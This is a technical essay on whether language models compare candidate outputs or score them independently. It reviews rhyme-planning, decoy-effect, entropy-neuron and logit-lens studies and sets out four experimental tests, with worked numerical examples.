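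This is good evidence that the model represented more than one ending in advance and that these representations affected what it wrote. It does not show that the model compared them. Suppose "rabbit" has an internal score of 3 and "habit" a score of 2, and neither affects the other. Suppressing "rabbit" reduces its score to 0, so the model writes "habit", whose unchanged score is now the highest. A winner-take-all process between the two words would give the same result.

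Later studies of rhyming have mostly tested whether models plan, which is a separate question from whether they compare candidate words. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit planning as choosing the next token to prepare for a later one that the model predicts, such as a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence for it. The weaker is that a probe can read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at one position much better than at others. The stronger is that replacing this state with one from a poem with a different rhyme shifts the output toward the new rhyme. But even a state that passes the stronger test might contain only one planned word, or several with independent scores.

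*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed both the rhyme they produced and the words leading up to it. The new words did not necessarily fit the new rhyme any better than the old ones had. The models therefore seem to represent a rhyme in advance without reliably building a line that suits it.

None of these results shows one candidate rhyme affecting another. In the Sokoban network, the researchers identified the weights through which one direction suppresses another, and removing those weights left both routes active. The equivalent finding for the couplet would be that strengthening "habit" weakens "rabbit" before the output layer, and that removing a particular connection between them stops this.

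## Tests that separate learned comparison from a fixed rule

An experiment can detect a learned comparison only if scoring each alternative independently would give a different result. When experimenters suppressed "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "habit", but independent scoring would also have produced "habit". Researchers can test for a comparison by changing one alternative and measuring the others' scores, swapping the selection rule, intervening on one alternative inside the network, or reading the ranking at each layer. All four tests can mislead, and two of them cannot detect a comparison on their own.

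### Changing one alternative

Suppose the options in the question about the colour of corn are blue, yellow, red and grey, and the letters A to D have logits of 2, 3, 0.5 and 0. An experimenter replaces grey with gold and runs the network again. If the network scores each option independently, only D's logit can change. If the gap between the logits of A and B also changes, option D has probably influenced at least one of their scores.

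The experimenter should measure this gap rather than the probabilities. If D's logit rises to 2.5 and the others stay the same, B's probability falls from 67% to 49% and A's from 25% to 18%, only because softmax divides by a larger total. The gap between B's and A's logits is still 1. An experimenter who has only the probabilities can calculate it as log(p_B / p_A).

Even the gap between two logits can change without any comparison. Most transformers divide the final vector by a measure of its size before the output layer. If that divisor doubles, the four logits become 1, 1.5, 0.25 and 0 (ignoring biases), and the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.5. This has the same effect as doubling the temperature, but it happens inside the network.

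Some neurons seem to specialise in making the token probabilities more even without changing the ranking much. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their output weights are unusually large but point almost entirely in directions that the output layer maps to nearly zero. An active entropy neuron therefore makes the final vector longer while adding almost nothing to any logit directly. The normalisation layer then divides by a larger number, which evens out the probabilities and leaves the order of the tokens nearly unchanged.

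To check this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

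One of these neurons makes GPT-2 Small less confident on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the output (how evenly the probability is spread) by up to 70%.

Entropy neurons are trained and can affect every gap between logits, but they don't rank anything. If "gold" makes the model less certain than "grey" does, such a neuron could shrink the gap between A and B. An experimenter with access to the network can freeze the divisor, as Stolfo and colleagues did. Another option is a ratio of two gaps, such as (z_B − z_A) / (z_B − z_C). This is 0.4 both before and after the divisor doubles, so a change in the ratio can't come from rescaling alone.

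### Added options and decoys

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) applied this test to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were mostly customer requests to classify. For each text, the researchers first offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option and measured how the log-odds between the original two changed.

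Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so some change would appear even if the third option had no effect. The researchers therefore ran every list twice and subtracted the noise:

y = ΔL² − (n_c² + n_2²) / 2

ΔL is the change in the log-odds, n_c is the difference between repeated runs with the third option, and n_2 is the difference between repeated runs without it. For example, if ΔL is 0.3, n_c is 0.2 and n_2 is 0.1, then y is 0.065, which corresponds to a real shift of about 0.25. A single value of y is unreliable, but the average of y over many texts estimates the squared shift.

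On the two main datasets, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, depending on the option added. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Even a news topic unrelated to the request, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, caused a shift of 0.20 to 0.23, which independent scoring can't explain.

The researchers also added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Under independent scoring, a paraphrase that scored as high as the original would have reduced the correct label's average probability from 66% to about 49%. That probability fell only to 64%, because the paraphrase's share came mainly from the original wording.

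For comparison, Kev-4B scores each option independently by design, and its log-odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the test gives nearly zero when it should. The log-odds of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which had all the options in its prompt, shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. But on the contested texts, where both original labels were plausible, Qwen chose correctly between the two only 55% of the time, compared with 75% for Kev-4B and 73% for Jev. Strong interaction between options therefore doesn't show that a model compares them well.

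Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev encodes the whole list jointly, though they did not test the mechanism. However, some shifts in the odds can occur without a comparison. Unrelated and randomly chosen options moved the odds slightly toward the correct label, but only where Jev already favoured it. This looks more like a general sharpening of the output than a response to the particular option.

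Decoy effects are harder to explain as rescaling. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates. In one example, the first candidate for a nursing job had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the second had six and three. They then added a decoy with two and five years, who was worse than the first candidate on both measures but worse than the second on only one.

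With independent scores and softmax, adding a candidate increases the denominator, so no existing candidate can become more probable. Yet decoys that were worse than only the first candidate raised its probability for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. Decoys that were worse than only the second candidate helped that candidate instead, and decoys that were worse than both had little effect. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) also reports this effect and three other effects of added options in several GPT models.

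These results are good evidence that the options interact, but the models may not have compared the candidates. Two candidates with more experience of patient care might make patient care seem more important for the job. That would raise the first candidate's score even if the network then scored each candidate separately.

Research on "context effects" also includes experiments that don't change the options. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical use. A model could produce this result by using the prompt to score each product separately, without comparing them.

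### Misleading changes and missing ones

Adding or removing an option also changes the length of the list and often the position of the other options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as lists grow, models put more probability on early options and respond less to where the correct answer is. For this reason, Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all orders of the candidates. Replacing an option is safer than removing it, because the number and positions of the options stay the same.

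Any edit to a prompt can have side effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that adding a neutral sentence to the agents' written reasoning changed their preferred action in 9.6% of cases. An experimenter who replaces grey with gold should therefore also make a comparable edit elsewhere in the prompt and check that the first edit has a larger effect.

A lack of change doesn't rule out comparison either. The network that subtracts its largest input from every input does compare them, but the gaps between its logits are the same as in the copying network.

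Effects can also cancel. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a formula that splits the score of option j on a list S into separate contributions:

u_j(S) = Σ v_j(T), summed over every subset T of the other options

The term for the empty set is j's own score, and under independent scoring every other term is zero. Removing D from the full list subtracts v_B({D}) + v_B({A, D}) + v_B({C, D}) + v_B({A, C, D}) from B's score. If the first of these terms is −1, the second is +1 and the other two are zero, the removal has no effect, even though D lowers B's score by 1 when A is absent. Testing several lists reduces the chance of missing such a cancellation.

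### Swapping the selection rule

An experimenter can also save the logits from a single run and apply different selection rules to them. Any difference between the results must come from the rules, because the network ran only once.

With an argmax, the network that copies three numbers to its logits finds the largest number. If the argmax is replaced by a rule that returns the position of the second-highest logit, the network finds the second-largest number when there are no ties. It returns position 2 for (9, 5, 3) and position 3 for (1, 5, 3). Someone who saw only the answers might think the network had learned a new skill, although its weights are the same.

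A result that holds under both greedy decoding and sampling doesn't show that the network compares its inputs. Given (4, 9, 2), the copying network favours position 2 with either method, at any sampling temperature, because 9 is the largest of its three independent scores.

Swapping the rule is most useful for finding effects caused by the measurement. Jev, for example, rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. In a pilot, a third of these probabilities were exactly zero, which would make the log-odds infinite or undefined. Rajput and colleagues therefore added 0.005 to every probability. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with 0.01, so the shifts are unlikely to be an artefact of the amount added.

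The test is harder to interpret on longer texts, because once two decoders choose different tokens, the network receives different inputs and later differences no longer come from the rules alone. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing the rules at a single position or by making both runs continue from the same text.

The effect of swapping a rule inside the network is harder to interpret, because the later layers learned to work with the original rule. When Lv and colleagues removed the routers from Phi-3.5-MoE without retraining it, accuracy fell almost to chance, but that drop doesn't show that the routers had compared the experts.

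### Intervening on one alternative

The most direct evidence comes from finding an activation in the network that represents one alternative's score, then changing only that activation.

As the rhyming experiment showed, checking whether the winner changes is not enough. Suppose blue has an internal score of 2 and yellow has 3. An experimenter who raises blue's score to 4 also needs to measure yellow's score before the output layer. Yellow's score falls in a winner-take-all process but stays at 3 if the words are scored independently.

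Another test is to cut the connections between alternatives. When researchers removed the connections through which two routes in the Sokoban network suppressed each other, both routes stayed active. In the Qwen experiments, researchers instead changed the result of the comparison, which often changed the answer regardless of which of the two numbers differed.

Stolfo and colleagues used a method that could cut some connections between options in a transformer. They forced selected attention heads to read only the first token, so the heads could no longer bring in information from other positions. Doing this to a head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated text made an entropy neuron much less active. Disabling either of two similar heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three reduced the neuron's activity more than disabling the first alone.

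An experimenter could use the same method to stop one colour's position from attending to the colours before it. But the position that produces the answer could still attend to all four, and a multilayer perceptron there could compare them. Blocking attention between the colours would not prevent that comparison, because it would happen within a single position. The experimenter would have to find the neurons that perform it, as the Qwen researchers tried to do.

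An intervention may also push the output directly instead of changing what the network represents about an alternative. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) studied this problem in models playing strategic games. Changing activations along a direction associated with the games' incentives shifted the models' choices. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that pointed toward the answer tokens, the effect mostly disappeared at layer 79 but remained at layer 65. The intervention at layer 79 had therefore mostly raised the logits of particular answers, while the one at layer 65 had probably changed something the network used to choose.

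The same study compared the incentive direction with three control directions made by permuting the incentives. In two Qwen models, the incentive direction had a larger effect than any of the controls, but the result in a Llama model was inconclusive. Without such controls, it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the specific direction or from disturbing the model in general.

A negative result is also weak evidence, because backup heads may take over from the parts the experimenter disables. The experimenter could restore a suspected connection in a damaged network and check whether the suppression returns, which would help show that the connection matters.

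### Reading the ranking layer by layer

The logit lens, which applies the output layer to a middle layer's state, can also rank tokens at every layer. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, used it to find the layer at which each place in the final ranking settles, meaning that the same token holds that place in all later layers. In their illustration, "toy" settles in first place, "ball" in second place one layer later, and "ribbon" in third place one layer after that.

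The tests covered GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles; ViT-L/16, an image classifier, on 5,000 images; and Whisper-large, a speech recognition model, on 5,000 recordings. They included only cases in which first place settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, higher places settled earlier in all three models, though in Whisper only for the first three places.

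The researchers measured the order with a strict version of Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of places that settled in the right order minus the number that settled in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Two places that settle in the same layer count as a wrong pair. If first place settles at layer 30 and the next two both settle at layer 35, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

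They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a layer's state which place the model had yet to settle next. The results were:

| Model | Strict τ | Classifier accuracy, % | Chance, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 0.187 | 91.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT2-XL, random weights | 0.082 | 86.1 | 33.3 |
| ViT-L/16, trained | 0.149 | 63.8 | 20.0 |
| Whisper-large, trained | 0.210 | 52.7 | 25.0 |

A τ of 0.187 means that on average about 59% of pairs settled in the right order. The tendency is modest, but it was stronger than in any of 1,000 random shuffles of the settling layers. The classifier did no better than chance on random vectors, so it was using information in the models' states.

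Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that transformers determine their top tokens one after another, as a series of separate tasks. An untrained model with random weights showed the same tendency, though more weakly. This counts against any explanation that relies on learning alone, because an untrained model can't have learned to compare tokens.

Part of the order follows from the definition of settling. When the token in second place overtakes the leader, both places change at once. Second place can settle before first only if the leader drops to third or below in the same layer where a token from third or below takes the lead, which should be rare. Shuffling the settling layers removes this dependence, so it can't show how much of the order the dependence explains.

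The method also supplies the comparison itself, because the analyst sorts the logits at each layer. Suppose the lens gives four tokens these logits, which each token builds up without any influence from the others:

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Q | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Token P ranks first from layer 1, token Q ranks second from layer 2, and token S takes third place at layer 3. The ranks settle in order from first to third, even though no token's score affects another's.

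The researchers also intervened on GPT2-XL, using 200 pairs of positions where the model predicted the same token but first place settled at least ten layers apart. They copied the state from the position that settled early into the next layer at the other position. First place usually settled at once in the new run if it had already settled in the copied state, but almost never did if the copied state came from before that point.

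They interpret this as a switch that makes the model move on to the next token. But the copied state also contains the information the lens uses to calculate the logits. If the predicted token already has a clear lead in that state, it may keep that lead in the new run without any switch.

Reading the ranking layer by layer can still show roughly when an answer becomes readable, which helps researchers decide where to intervene. In GPT2-XL, when the first-ranked token was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled in second place at least seven layers before the end, but 17% of the time if it reached second place only in the last layer. A token that settles early may have stronger evidence behind it, so a learned comparison isn't needed to explain this result either.

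### Finding the best item without written reasoning

An early informal experiment tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo could find the item with the highest value in a list. Each item was an index and a short list of digits, and its value was the digit at that index, counting from zero. For example, (1, [3, 1, 2]) has a value of 1, (0, [3, 2, 1]) has a value of 3, and (2, [1, 3, 2]) has a value of 2, so the second item has the highest value.

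GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with only a letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, while GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list. A model that has already read the instructions can calculate each item's value as it reads the item. If the instructions come last, it has to look back at the items from the few remaining positions, which neither model could do successfully.

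The transformer's architecture may explain the difference. A transformer can apply the same weights to different items at different positions, but at a single position each set of weights in a layer runs only once. To evaluate several items in parallel at one position, it would need several copies of the same calculation.

However, GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly at calculating the value of a single item when the instructions came last. Its failure may therefore have had more to do with scoring the items than with comparing them. Success would not have shown that the model had learned to compare items either, since scoring each one independently is enough to find the best. Asking for the second-best item would have been a better test.

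### Four tests of the answer B

The patching experiment on Olmo 7B Instruct showed roughly where the network selects the letter B, but not whether it compares the colours. The table shows how the four tests would apply to the question about corn, whose options are blue, yellow, red and grey.

| Test | Procedure | If the network scores each colour independently | If it compares the colours |
|---|---|---|---|
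| Change one alternative | Replace grey with gold and measure the logits of A, B and C | The gaps keep the same ratios | The ratios may change |
| Swap the selection rule | Save the logits, then apply an argmax over four letters, an argmax over all tokens, and sampling | Any difference comes from the rule | Any difference still comes from the rule |
| Intervene on one alternative | Lower yellow's internal score, measure blue's, then cut the connections between them | Blue's score stays the same | Blue's score may rise, but not once the connections are cut |
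| Read the ranking by layer | Apply the output layer after every layer and find where B takes a lasting lead | B takes the lead at some layer | B also takes the lead at some layer |
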